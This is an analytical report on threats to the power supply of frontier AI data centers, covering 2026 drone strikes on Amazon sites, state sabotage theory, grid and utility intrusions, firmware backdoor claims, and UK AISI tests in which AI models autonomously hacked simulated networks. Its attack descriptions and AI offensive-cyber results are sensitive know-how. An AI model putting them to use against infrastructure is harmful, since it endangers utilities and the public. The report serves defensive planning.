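Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense institute. These seem to be the first deliberate physical strikes on commercial data centers in wartime.

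Amazon said that the strikes damaged the buildings and "disrupted power delivery to our infrastructure", and that firefighting caused water damage (Fortune, 2026). In a notice reproduced by 404 Media, Amazon told customers that the fire department had shut off both the power and the generators at one site. Backup generators are no help while firefighters need the electricity off. Amazon has not said which electrical equipment the strikes damaged, so this case can't be used to estimate how long repairs to the power supply alone would have taken.

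The strikes interrupted 25 Amazon services and affected 34 others, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps in the region had outages. Amazon's cloud regions consist of zones that can back each other up, an arrangement designed for local accidents such as a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup failed because the attack disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once.

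Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, but in mid-September, six and a half months after the strikes, it announced that it could not restore several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It was still working on the others in the UAE. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) notes that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what Amazon's regional services are designed to withstand. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies, but those who had stored their data only at the lost sites could not recover it. For a lab, the equivalent would be losing every checkpoint of a training run.

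The six and a half months were only partly the result of one morning. Georgia Tech (2026), an analysis by a doctoral student of international security, cites a Financial Times report of another strike on an Amazon data center in Bahrain on 1 April. Repair crews also had to work in a war zone. A site in a country at peace might recover sooner from the same damage, if it could get the parts.

More strikes followed during the year.

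| Date in 2026 | Data center | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Missile strike, apparently American or Israeli |
| 1 April | Amazon, Bahrain | Further drone strike |
| 2 April | Oracle, Dubai | Iranian state media claimed an attack |
| Early October | Several in Ukraine | Russian strikes disrupted internet and television |
| 8 to 11 October | Three Yandex sites, Russia | Widespread failures of cloud and AI services |
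| 14 October | Sberbank, Russia | Strike on a data center and AI hub |
| 18 October | VKontakte, Russia | Strike on a data center for the social network |

The dates of the Russian losses come from Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, treats the damage to Oracle's data center in Dubai as fact, but Georgia Tech attributes the claim only to Iranian state media.

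Yandex, often called Russia's Google, is the most useful case for an AI company. It had practiced for losing one of its six data centers, then lost three in four days. A company with six equal sites can use up to 83 percent of its total capacity and still survive the loss of any one, but to survive the loss of three it can use only half. Few companies would leave half their machines idle in peacetime, so a coordinated attack can overwhelm a reserve that was reasonable for accidents.

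The strikes also hit machines for training AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says that Yandex's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips, were in the affected data centers. Export restrictions will make the chips hard for Russia to replace. Most experts in the Associated Press story expected repairs to take months, if not years. The attacks may have set Russia far behind in the AI race, as a Russian internet activist said, and still have a minimal effect on the global race, as the Council on Foreign Relations expects, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the leaders.

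Probably none of these attacks was meant to slow AI. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to impose economic costs on the Gulf states and American companies, to affect or learn about military computing, and to disrupt daily life. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency called the Bahrain site a deliberate target, chosen to identify the role of such centers in enemy military activity. Georgia Tech is more skeptical that the sites were singled out. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and only a small share of those that got through reached data centers, so the sites may simply have been convenient to hit. Ukraine was retaliating, while Russia's defense ministry described its Ukrainian targets as data centers used by the military, according to *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military*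 (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe a more specific motive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) would fear that the rival could gain an overwhelming military advantage, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The government would want to stop the project before it finished, because afterwards might be too late.

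"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that states are already in a standoff, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The expectation that rivals would sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance in AI should discourage states from making one. The paper's ladder of escalation begins with espionage and covert sabotage, moves on to open cyberattacks, for instance on power plants near a data center, and ends with physical attacks on data centers.

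A saboteur who wants to limit escalation might target the electricity supply, because an outage need not injure anyone and can look like an accident. But a short outage delays a training run by only hours, which would hardly affect a contest that lasts years. To cause a serious delay, the attacker would have to interrupt the supply repeatedly or destroy equipment that takes months to replace, and either would be harder to pass off as an accident.

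Power cuts also leave the model's weights and the researchers' knowledge intact. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that a rival could get around this limitation by waiting until an American lab came close to superintelligence, stealing what it needed, and then deniably sabotaging the lab's further work while its own companies finished developing the technology. A few months' delay would be worth much more to a state with a stolen copy of the model than to one trying to stop the technology altogether.

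*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) disputes the deterrence theory. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile attack is visible and its consequences are nearly certain. AI progress is much harder to observe from outside, and no clear event marks when a rival should act. Sabotage might also only delay a project, and the state that attempted it would risk retaliation, perhaps war.

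A defender of the theory could reply that even an uncertain threat can make a government cautious, and that a delay may leave time to negotiate. This is fair, but if neither side can tell how far along the other is, each may still strike too early or too late. The critique seems to be a strong argument that mutual sabotage would not keep the peace, but it is a much weaker reason to think that nobody will try, since a frightened government can misjudge its rival's progress and attack anyway.

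The theory also creates a problem for anyone protecting a data center, because it relies on each side's projects staying vulnerable. A lab that hardens its power supply weakens its rivals' ability to stop it, and a rival that foresees this might strike before the work is finished. Hardening is still an easy choice for an individual company, because a vulnerable site attracts criminals and extremists as well as states.

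Most American and Chinese data centers are in their home countries, which the Modern War Institute says protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks by other states. A missile strike on a campus in Texas would mean war with the United States. Frontier campuses abroad have less protection. Iran has explicitly threatened the Stargate campus in the UAE, and the Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that the project is now under review.

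### What protection can do

Most data centers have fences, controlled entrances and cameras. Kahn notes that these measures are meant to stop spies and saboteurs on the ground and do little against an attack from the air. They can also fail on the ground. After the Metcalf attack, PG&E announced $100 million of security improvements over three years, but in August 2014 burglars got into the same substation and stole construction tools.

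Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the Guardian that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defense. Missile defense is a job for governments, which have many other places to protect. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia does not have enough air defenses for such a large country.

A wide, empty zone around the equipment gives guards more time to react and reduces the harm to neighbors. It requires land, and it cannot include the power lines, which may run for many miles across land that the data center's operator does not own. Underground data centers, which the UAE is considering according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, would also still need a power supply from the surface.

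Secrecy may help a little. After the January attack, Berlin's economy senator, Franziska Giffey, said the attackers had probably used public data to choose their location, and called for security to take priority over transparency. The attackers replied, in effect, that the cables were not publicly documented. Utilities can't keep everything secret, because they have to share some maps with builders, emergency crews and customers.

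Alarms and sensors are useful only if someone can respond in time. In September 2025 the Berlin fire service received a report of a fire at about 3:30 a.m., according to the committee's minutes, but firefighters did not connect it with a large blackout before the power failed at 5:09. An earlier warning to the grid operator might have given large customers an hour and a half to save their work and start their generators, though it would not have saved the cables. Burkard Dregger, a legislator for the governing Christian Democrats, listed alarms, sensors, cameras, drones, stronger construction and a redundant network as possible protections. He said he believed only federal law could set security standards for the companies that run the infrastructure.

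A redundant network does the most to limit the effect of a successful attack on the grid, as it did for PG&E's customers in 2013. It is expensive because it requires a second line and a second set of transformers that normally run below capacity. The two routes need to be far enough apart that one attack can't reach both. Iran hit two of Amazon's zones in the Gulf on the same morning, even though they were separate data centers. Spare equipment shortens the repair when redundancy fails, but a spare stored beside the original may burn with it.

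An owner can estimate roughly how much protection is worth. If a six-month outage costs $4 billion, a measure that reduces the yearly chance of one by one percentage point is worth $40 million a year. PG&E's program after Metcalf cost about $33 million a year and covered several substations. Nobody knows the probability of such an attack, so the owner has to guess how much any measure would reduce it. But simple, cheap additions like those the special forces operator described would pay for themselves even if the reduction were tiny.

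Insurance spreads the financial loss from an attack but doesn't restore any computing. It may also become hard to buy in the Gulf. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* reports that Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. His figures are round numbers, and many drones cost more, but insurers have raised their prices for the region, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

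Harris and Harris accept that no data center can be impenetrable. They propose making attacks difficult enough that investigators can identify whoever is responsible, so that the United States can credibly threaten retaliation. This might restrain a government, but past grid attacks have been hard to attribute. Nobody has publicly claimed the Metcalf or Moore County attacks, and investigators had made no arrests years later. By January 2026, German police had not identified anyone behind the Volcano Group's attacks, although the group had been active since 2011.

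## Intrusions into grid and utility control systems

A utility's dispatchers open and close breakers by sending commands over a network, so an intruder who takes over that network can cut power without going near a substation. The first publicly known case was in Ukraine in 2015. The known blackouts of this kind have been short. Foreign hackers have also spent months or years inside utilities' networks without switching anything off, and American officials think these hackers are preparing for a war.

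### From an office computer to a breaker

A typical attack begins in the utility's office network, which handles email, invoices and staff records. The attacker then looks for a way into the operational technology (OT) network, the computers that control the equipment. Utilities try to keep this network separate from the office one. Once inside it, the attacker can open breakers, shut down machines or disable the control computers themselves. To recover, staff first disconnect the affected computers and go out to operate the equipment by hand.

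The middle stage of an intrusion, between gaining access and disrupting the system, is usually the slowest. Control systems differ from one utility to the next, so an attacker who wants a particular effect has to study the target's system, which can take months. This gives the utility a long time to notice the intruder, if it is monitoring for one.

Disabling the control computers doesn't necessarily cut the power. A breaker normally stays in its current position when its controller fails, so electricity can keep flowing even though dispatchers can't monitor or control it. But if an ordinary fault then opens the breaker, someone has to drive out to close it.

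According to HSToday, recovery from a cyberattack will probably be faster than from a physical attack, which can permanently damage equipment that takes years to replace. The cases so far support this.

### Attacks that did damage

| Target and date | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian distribution companies, December 2015 | About 250,000 people lost power | Up to about six hours |
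| Transmission substation near Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city lost power | About an hour |
| At least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Grid operators lost contact and remote control | Generation never stopped |
| Large Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | Security software blocked the attack | Heat supply never stopped |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | A turbine shut down | Short outage; heat supply continued |
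| Small British generator, July 2026 | The plant shut down | Four days |

The first Ukrainian attack cut power to 250,000 people, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. Utility staff restored supply within hours, largely by going to the substations and closing breakers by hand. The control systems took much longer to repair, and two months later the companies were still operating under constraints. A year after the first attack, a second one blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

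Both attacks interrupted public electricity supply in winter, but neither destroyed the heavy equipment. The crews were also used to operating substations by hand, an advantage that a more automated utility might lack.

The Polish attacks came on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares them to arson because their only purpose was destruction. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged control equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The distribution companies could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

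CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access that they could have interrupted generation at the farms, but it also cites analyses showing that the Polish grid would have remained stable that day even if all 30 had stopped. A grid can withstand the loss of many small sites more easily than a data center can the loss of its only substation.

The large heat and power plant supplies almost half a million customers. The attackers had been inside its network for a long time and had stolen sensitive information about its operations. Security software on the plant's computers stopped them only at the last stage of the attack, when they tried to erase the plant's data.

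The public did not learn of the attack on the smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents, for more than seven months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that the attackers had shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. The operators responded quickly enough to keep the heating on. Investigators then needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. The public record of such incidents is therefore probably incomplete, especially for the most recent year.

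Investigators also disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of a group often called Berserk Bear or Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group. CyberScoop reported that the Polish findings nevertheless led the American cybersecurity agency CISA to warn operators of critical infrastructure in the United States.

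The British case is much less certain. Energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", but he did not name the plant or the attacker. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the claim that Iranian hackers were responsible to the Telegraph's sources. *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (Irish Times, 2026) also reports that the shutdown lasted four days. The incident had no noticeable effect on the national supply. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz that four days could be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

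### Access held in reserve

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that security companies and the US government link to the Chinese state. It has broken into the networks of American utilities and other critical infrastructure, including networks in Guam and near other military bases. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* describes the best-documented case.

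The hackers entered the systems of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility that serves two towns northwest of Boston, in February 2023. The utility learned of the intrusion just before Thanksgiving, when the FBI called its assistant general manager on a Friday. Federal agents arrived the following Monday. According to SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, the utility was already installing monitoring for its operational technology when the intrusion was discovered.

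The hackers moved between the utility's computers and copied data, but The Record's account mentions no outage or damaged equipment. Dragos, which helped with the investigation, found that the group wanted information on OT operating procedures and the physical layout of the grid. Dragos found no theft of sensitive customer data. The utility then redesigned its network so that the hackers' knowledge of it would no longer help them.

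CISA and the FBI believe that Volt Typhoon is gaining access to infrastructure so that it could disrupt or destroy it in a crisis, most likely one over Taiwan. China denies any involvement. The data the group chose to steal supports the American view, because a criminal would find customer records easier to sell than a map of a small town's substations. But the same data would also be useful for ordinary espionage, and nobody outside the group can be sure what it would do with its access.

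The scale of the campaign is also uncertain. American officials have declined to give a reliable count of victims, saying that any number would probably be too low. Several US agencies said in a February 2024 advisory that the hackers had kept footholds in some victims' IT networks for at least five years, but access to an IT network does not by itself give control of grid equipment such as breakers.

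This access can lose its value when a utility discovers it or replaces a computer. A state that wants to rely on it during a war needs to maintain it in many places and accept that some of it will fail. Layout data stays useful much longer because substations seldom move, so the hackers would still know where Littleton's equipment is even if its new network design shut them out.

### What an intrusion would do to a frontier campus

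Published accounts of the Ukrainian, Polish, British and Littleton cases describe no harm to an AI data center, so any estimate of the effect on a frontier lab is an inference from the effects on other victims.

Suppose an intruder opened the breakers that supply a one-gigawatt campus, and the utility needed six hours to restore power, as in Ukraine in 2015. If the campus had no backup power and needed another five hours to restart, it would be idle for 11 hours, which would waste about $10 million at $22 million a day. A campus with working generators would lose much less, although switching to them has its own risks, as Google found in London.

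A campus may depend on a single dedicated substation, whereas the attackers in Ukraine had to operate breakers at many substations to black out a region. A single substation also gives the repair crew only one place to visit, and recovery might take less than an hour if trained staff are nearby and have permission to operate the equipment. The breakers may belong to the utility even when the campus's electricians are closest to them, so the utility and the campus operator need to agree in advance on who may close them.

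An intruder who kept access could interrupt the supply again after the first recovery, forcing any training run to restart again. Utility staff can prevent this by disconnecting the remote controls and operating the substation by hand, but they may have to staff it around the clock until they trust the system again. A utility with several damaged substations might restore other customers before a data center.

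If the attack instead resembled the one on the Polish wind farms, the campus could keep computing. But dispatchers would be unable to monitor or control one of the largest loads on their network, and might ask the campus to reduce its demand as a precaution. Staff would also take longer to restore power after any ordinary fault.

Behind-the-meter power removes the dependence on the utility's control room, but the on-site plant has its own control system. The Polish turbine and the British generator show that an attack can stop generation at a small plant. If a four-day shutdown like the British one left a one-gigawatt campus without power, the idle computing would cost about $88 million. Only a campus connected to the grid could avoid some or all of this loss by buying power from the utility.

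Dividing generation among many small engines helps only if an intruder cannot stop them all from one control system. A campus with both a grid connection and its own plant has two independent supplies only if their controls are also independent. Engineers already consider whether supplies share fuel or cables, and they should treat a shared control network the same way.

Early warning would reduce the damage even if it did not prevent the outage. HSToday recommends that utilities and data centers agree on how to notify each other during an incident, practice together, and compare readings of voltage, frequency and network traffic. With a few minutes' notice, a lab could save a checkpoint and move some inference to other sites. A lab that rents its computers may need to arrange this through the data center operator.

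### The utility's right to disconnect a campus

If demand threatens to exceed supply, the regional grid operator can order utilities to disconnect some customers to keep the whole network from collapsing. This is called firm load shedding. Curtailment is the broader term for making a customer use less power.

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, makes large computational loads part of these plans. It generally covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those connecting after 2025 must have arrangements, including any necessary equipment, that let the utility curtail their load during firm load shedding. In an emergency, the grid operator, ERCOT, can also direct some large customers with backup generators to use them or reduce demand.

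The rule seems fair to other customers. When Texas ran short of power in February 2021, forced outages lasted almost three days and left millions of homes without heat. Disconnecting one gigawatt of computing could keep several hundred thousand homes supplied. But a lab has to treat the utility's right to disconnect it as a dependency, like a transformer or a gas pipeline. Three days without power would waste about $66 million of computing at a one-gigawatt site.

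A legitimate curtailment is much easier for a data center to handle than an attack. The data center usually has some warning from the weather forecast, and the grid operator can call before the utility acts. It can then shed load in an orderly way, starting with training workloads. An intruder misusing the same controls would be unlikely to give notice, so the data center could lose power before it had time to do this.

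HSToday warns that the shared connections between utilities and data centers could introduce cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The warning is general and does not cover the equipment that utilities would use for curtailment under Senate Bill 6. But the concern applies to any command that can disconnect a campus remotely, because the campus then depends on the security of whoever can send that command. The grid-interactive UPS raises a similar problem on a smaller scale.

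False commands to several campuses at once could harm the grid as well as the labs. Utilities continuously balance supply with demand, and a sudden loss of demand can push voltage and frequency too high. In July 2024, an unplanned disconnection in Northern Virginia removed 1,500 MW of load at once, although no attack caused it.

Having someone at the campus confirm each command would be a defense, but it could defeat the purpose of the law if the data center had the power to refuse, because a utility minutes from a collapse needs to know that the load will drop. A sensible compromise would be for the utility to ask the campus to reduce its own demand first, and to disconnect it remotely only as a last resort. The utility could require two people to approve the disconnection, and the campus could have a separate telephone line for checking that the order is real. Both measures would cost little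 compared with leaving the campus idle for three days.

### How AI changes the attacker's costs

AI can help intruders understand unfamiliar equipment faster, which is a slow stage in the middle of an attack. Hackers once had to study technical manuals or obtain a device to do this. Experts interviewed for Sabin's *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) think that AI has reduced the time, cost and expertise required, without fundamentally changing how hackers break in. In August 2026, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated program against a type of device involved in attacks on American water systems.

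Those attacks caused limited disruption. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. One security expert had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British power plant incident, but that does not establish that AI was involved in it.

The best measurements of what AI can do alone come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no planted attack route. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

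The attack was also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI put the median cost at $168, less than a hundredth of the $20,000 that a special forces operator estimated for a physical strike on a data center. The two attacks are not equivalent, because the model compromised a network, while the operator was describing damage that might take six months to repair.

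Despite its name, Zero Energy is a simulated company network, not a utility, so it most closely matches the first stage of an attack on the grid. No security team was watching during the test, OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real utility may have better defenders than the simulation or much worse ones; Littleton, for example, did not find its intruders until the FBI called.

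An older AISI test, Cooling Tower, more closely resembles an attack on a utility because its network focuses on operational technology (OT). In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had failed to complete it. The following month, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. This result weakens the hope that unfamiliar industrial equipment will keep AI out, but it does not show that the model could black out a city, because the network was small and undefended and the model started with access to it.

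AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing, measuring each task by the time a human expert would need for it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or almost threefold growth in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI warns that it has few long tasks and few human timings for them, so the exact rates are uncertain, but there is little doubt that the abilities are growing.

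Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency covers many industries, so this finding is not specific to utilities. It says attacks have become cheaper partly because of cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. A frontier lab's safeguards on its own products therefore only partly protect the utility that supplies its data centers.

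These attacks exploit old weaknesses. In Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), NCSC head Richard Horne blames flaws that organizations "tolerated for far too long" and that AI can now find on a huge scale. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Basic precautions still help. At the large Polish plant, security software blocked an attacker who had spent months preparing.

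Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, and software companies are already correcting hundreds in a single update. Utilities will benefit more slowly because they may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a controller's software, whereas an office can update its computers overnight. The attacker's costs continue to fall in the meantime.

AI-assisted intrusion is probably most serious for small utilities. If an attack takes a skilled team ten months, most utilities that serve only two towns would not be worth the trouble. If a model can do much of the work for a few hundred dollars, an attacker can try hundreds of them and find the ones it can break into. Gigawatt campuses usually connect to high-voltage lines run by larger companies, so a lab may be safer than the towns around it, but it should still find out which smaller companies can operate equipment on its supply route.

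Utilities are also bringing AI into their own operations. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still have. It points out that the grid increasingly depends on AI, which depends on the grid for power. If a utility's control room relied on a model running at a data center the utility supplied, one blackout could disable both. The utility would need to be able to restore power without the model, as the Ukrainian crews did without their control rooms.

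## Firmware and remote access in power equipment

Many of the machines that carry power from the grid to a data center's chips contain small computers, and manufacturers often keep a remote connection to them for maintenance. An attacker who took over those computers could switch a machine off, damage it or falsify its readings without entering the utility's network.

### Which machines carry software

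| Equipment | Software | Usual remote access | What a compromise could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer core and coils | None | None | Nothing |
| Transformer monitors and voltage controls | Some, mostly in newer units | Owner, sometimes the manufacturer | Voltage, and warnings of a developing fault |
| Inverters | A lot | Owner, installer, manufacturer | Solar, wind and battery output |
| Battery management systems | A lot | Owner, manufacturer | Stored energy and the safety of the cells |
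| UPS units | A lot | Data center operator, manufacturer | Protection of the computers when the grid fails |
| Power distribution units | Little or none in basic models | Data center operator | Power to individual racks |
| Generator controllers | A moderate amount | Data center operator, manufacturer | Starting and running the generators |
| Server management controllers | A complete small computer | Cloud company or other server owner | Power to servers, and possibly their data |

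Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid. A battery management system keeps the cells within safe voltage and temperature limits. Both depend entirely on software. A transformer can work without any, but new large ones often come with monitors that report their temperature and condition over a network. *Securing the Modern Grid* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes research suggesting that false readings could hide a fault until the transformer failed.

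A compromised UPS or generator controller might cause no trouble for months, because operators depend on it only when the grid fails. In Google's London outage, staff discovered the faulty control logic only when they needed the generators. Regular tests under full load would catch many accidental faults of this kind, but an attacker could design tampered firmware to pass them.

Server management controllers have deep access to the servers they manage. Harris and Harris call them the "soft underbelly" of AI server security and report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the chips. They expect Chinese intelligence to target the company, though they describe no confirmed case of a compromised chip. The simpler controllers that run power and cooling equipment come from a wider range of suppliers, so a single flaw is less likely to affect most of the industry.

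### Accidental flaws

Public discussion often confuses three problems: a programming mistake, an undocumented communication device, and a backdoor, meaning hidden access that someone installed on purpose. Researchers can prove a mistake by demonstrating it on a device they bought, and an undocumented part by opening the case. Proving a backdoor also requires evidence of what the hidden part does and why it is there.

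In March 2022, the security company Armis disclosed the best-known flaws in data center power equipment. The three flaws were in Smart-UPS units from APC, a brand of the French company Schneider Electric, and could have let an attacker take over a unit remotely. Schneider Electric released fixes, and neither company knew of any attack that had used the flaws. These units mostly protect server rooms and small data halls, so the case is weak evidence about the much larger UPS systems at a gigawatt campus.

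Later that month, US agencies warned that intruders were getting into internet-connected UPS units from various manufacturers, often by using factory passwords that the owners had never changed. More careful programming by the manufacturers would not have prevented the intrusions that used those passwords.

Inverters have similar problems. Culler and colleagues report that in 2025 researchers found flaws in products from several major manufacturers, as well as tens of thousands of solar control pages open to anyone on the internet, not all of them exploitable. They describe the worst consequences as "largely theoretical" because researchers had mostly tested them in laboratories, but the attacks on Polish wind and solar farms came a month after their report.

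States can also exploit accidental flaws. A Chinese regulation from 2021 requires manufacturers to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what researchers may tell people abroad. Chinese officials may therefore learn of a weakness in an exported inverter before its owner can fix it. Even an honest manufacturer has to comply, so its products may be unsafe to use even if they have no backdoor.

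### Undocumented radios in inverters and batteries

In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. They had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Utilities normally put a firewall between an inverter and the internet, but a hidden radio could bypass it.

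The Reuters report relied on two unnamed people, who would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had examined. Without both numbers, readers cannot tell whether the experts found radios in one inverter in ten or one in ten thousand. The trade magazine that published *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) said it could not verify the information.

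The US Department of Energy did not deny the report. A spokesperson said manufacturers often failed to disclose their products' functions, which "may not have malicious intent" but which buyers needed to know about. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and smearing China's achievements, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Allegedly Finds Rogue Communication Devices in Chinese-Made Solar Tech*. Huawei, the world's largest inverter supplier, declined to comment.

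An unlisted radio may have an innocent explanation. A manufacturer might use the same circuit board, including its radio, in several products, or add the radio so that technicians can connect to equipment in remote places. In either case the radio would not be a backdoor, though anyone who could connect to it might misuse it. Three weeks after the Reuters story, Scott and Blackburn (2025), two Republican US senators, wrote to the Commerce Department that China must not have a "kill switch" in American power grids, but the published evidence does not show that the radios were one.

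Manufacturers may not need a hidden radio, because inverters have documented remote access for updates and maintenance. PV Tech's *'Rogue' devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025) reports that an unnamed executive at a leading European manufacturer said inverter companies could switch off the grid if they wanted to. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption in Europe. That is at most 2 percent of the more than 200 GW of European solar power that an industry group links to Chinese-made inverters.

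For a frontier lab, this is mostly a risk to the surrounding grid, unless the lab's campus runs on solar power or large batteries. US regulators have acted on the risk even though public evidence for it is thin. The Federal Communications Commission blocked new foreign-made inverters in July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*) and narrowed the restrictions a month later (Casper, 2026, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*).

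### Do Chinese transformers carry backdoors?

Harris and Harris write that "back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers". Their apparent source is CBN News' *'A Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, which bases the claim on one person, the engineer and consultant Joe Weiss. He told CBN that the United States had found such electronics in a Chinese-made transformer, and that this led President Trump to restrict foreign grid equipment in May 2020. He also said that the Energy Department intercepted the next large Chinese transformer to arrive.

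Weiss first made the claim in a blog post that month. He wrote that a utility had found the electronics while testing a newly delivered transformer, which "now resides at a government installation". In the CBN version, the backdoor was in an earlier transformer, and the government intercepted a different one. Both versions could be true if officials took two transformers, but only one seizure is on the public record.

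At least some of Weiss's details are secondhand. In Control Global's *ICS cyber security is the second coming of the Maginot Line*, he describes an unnamed contact telling him about a knock-off part in a Chinese transformer, then correcting him about which utility owned the transformer. Finding a knock-off part would not by itself show that anyone had planted a backdoor.

Soon after the claim appeared, three specialists at the security training company SANS examined it in *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7* (Conway, Lee and Shearer, 2020). They gave it a credibility score of zero, which on their scale means "cannot be determined"; a claim they thought improbable would have scored one. They found no link between the alleged discovery and the president's order. Weiss had compared the danger to Aurora, a 2007 laboratory test of an attack on large rotating machines such as generators, but they knew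 of no public analysis in which that attack targeted or started from a transformer.

Conway and colleagues also doubted that a state would build an attack into a transformer before shipping it. An attacker with remote access can correct mistakes, but a state that ships a built-in attack may have no second chance. Discovery would damage its exports. The attack would also need a trigger. A timer might go off at a useless moment, and an outside signal could be as easy to detect as an ordinary intrusion. These are good reasons to expect such backdoors to be rare, but a state preparing for a particular war might accept all three drawbacks.

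### The transformer the government seized

The seizure itself is well documented. The Western Area Power Administration, a federally owned utility, ordered the transformer from the Chinese manufacturer Jiangsu Huapeng (JSHP) in September 2017. It weighed about 250 tons, cost nearly $3 million and was meant for a substation in Colorado. According to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*, JSHP shipped it to Houston in August 2019. Before the ship docked, the utility told JSHP to cancel delivery and installation. The utility then moved the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico.

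JSHP's North American representative, Jim Cai, denied that the company's equipment contained a backdoor. The utility's chief executive would not discuss the transformer, saying the information was protected. The journalist Llewellyn King told CBN News that the government's silence meant "there must be fire". But officials might also stay silent if the laboratory had found nothing and they did not want to admit diverting a $3 million transformer on a false suspicion.

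Some of the Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted by Alrich (2020), thought officials had taken the transformer because they suspected someone had altered its electronics. The sources did not know whether the laboratory had found any alterations.

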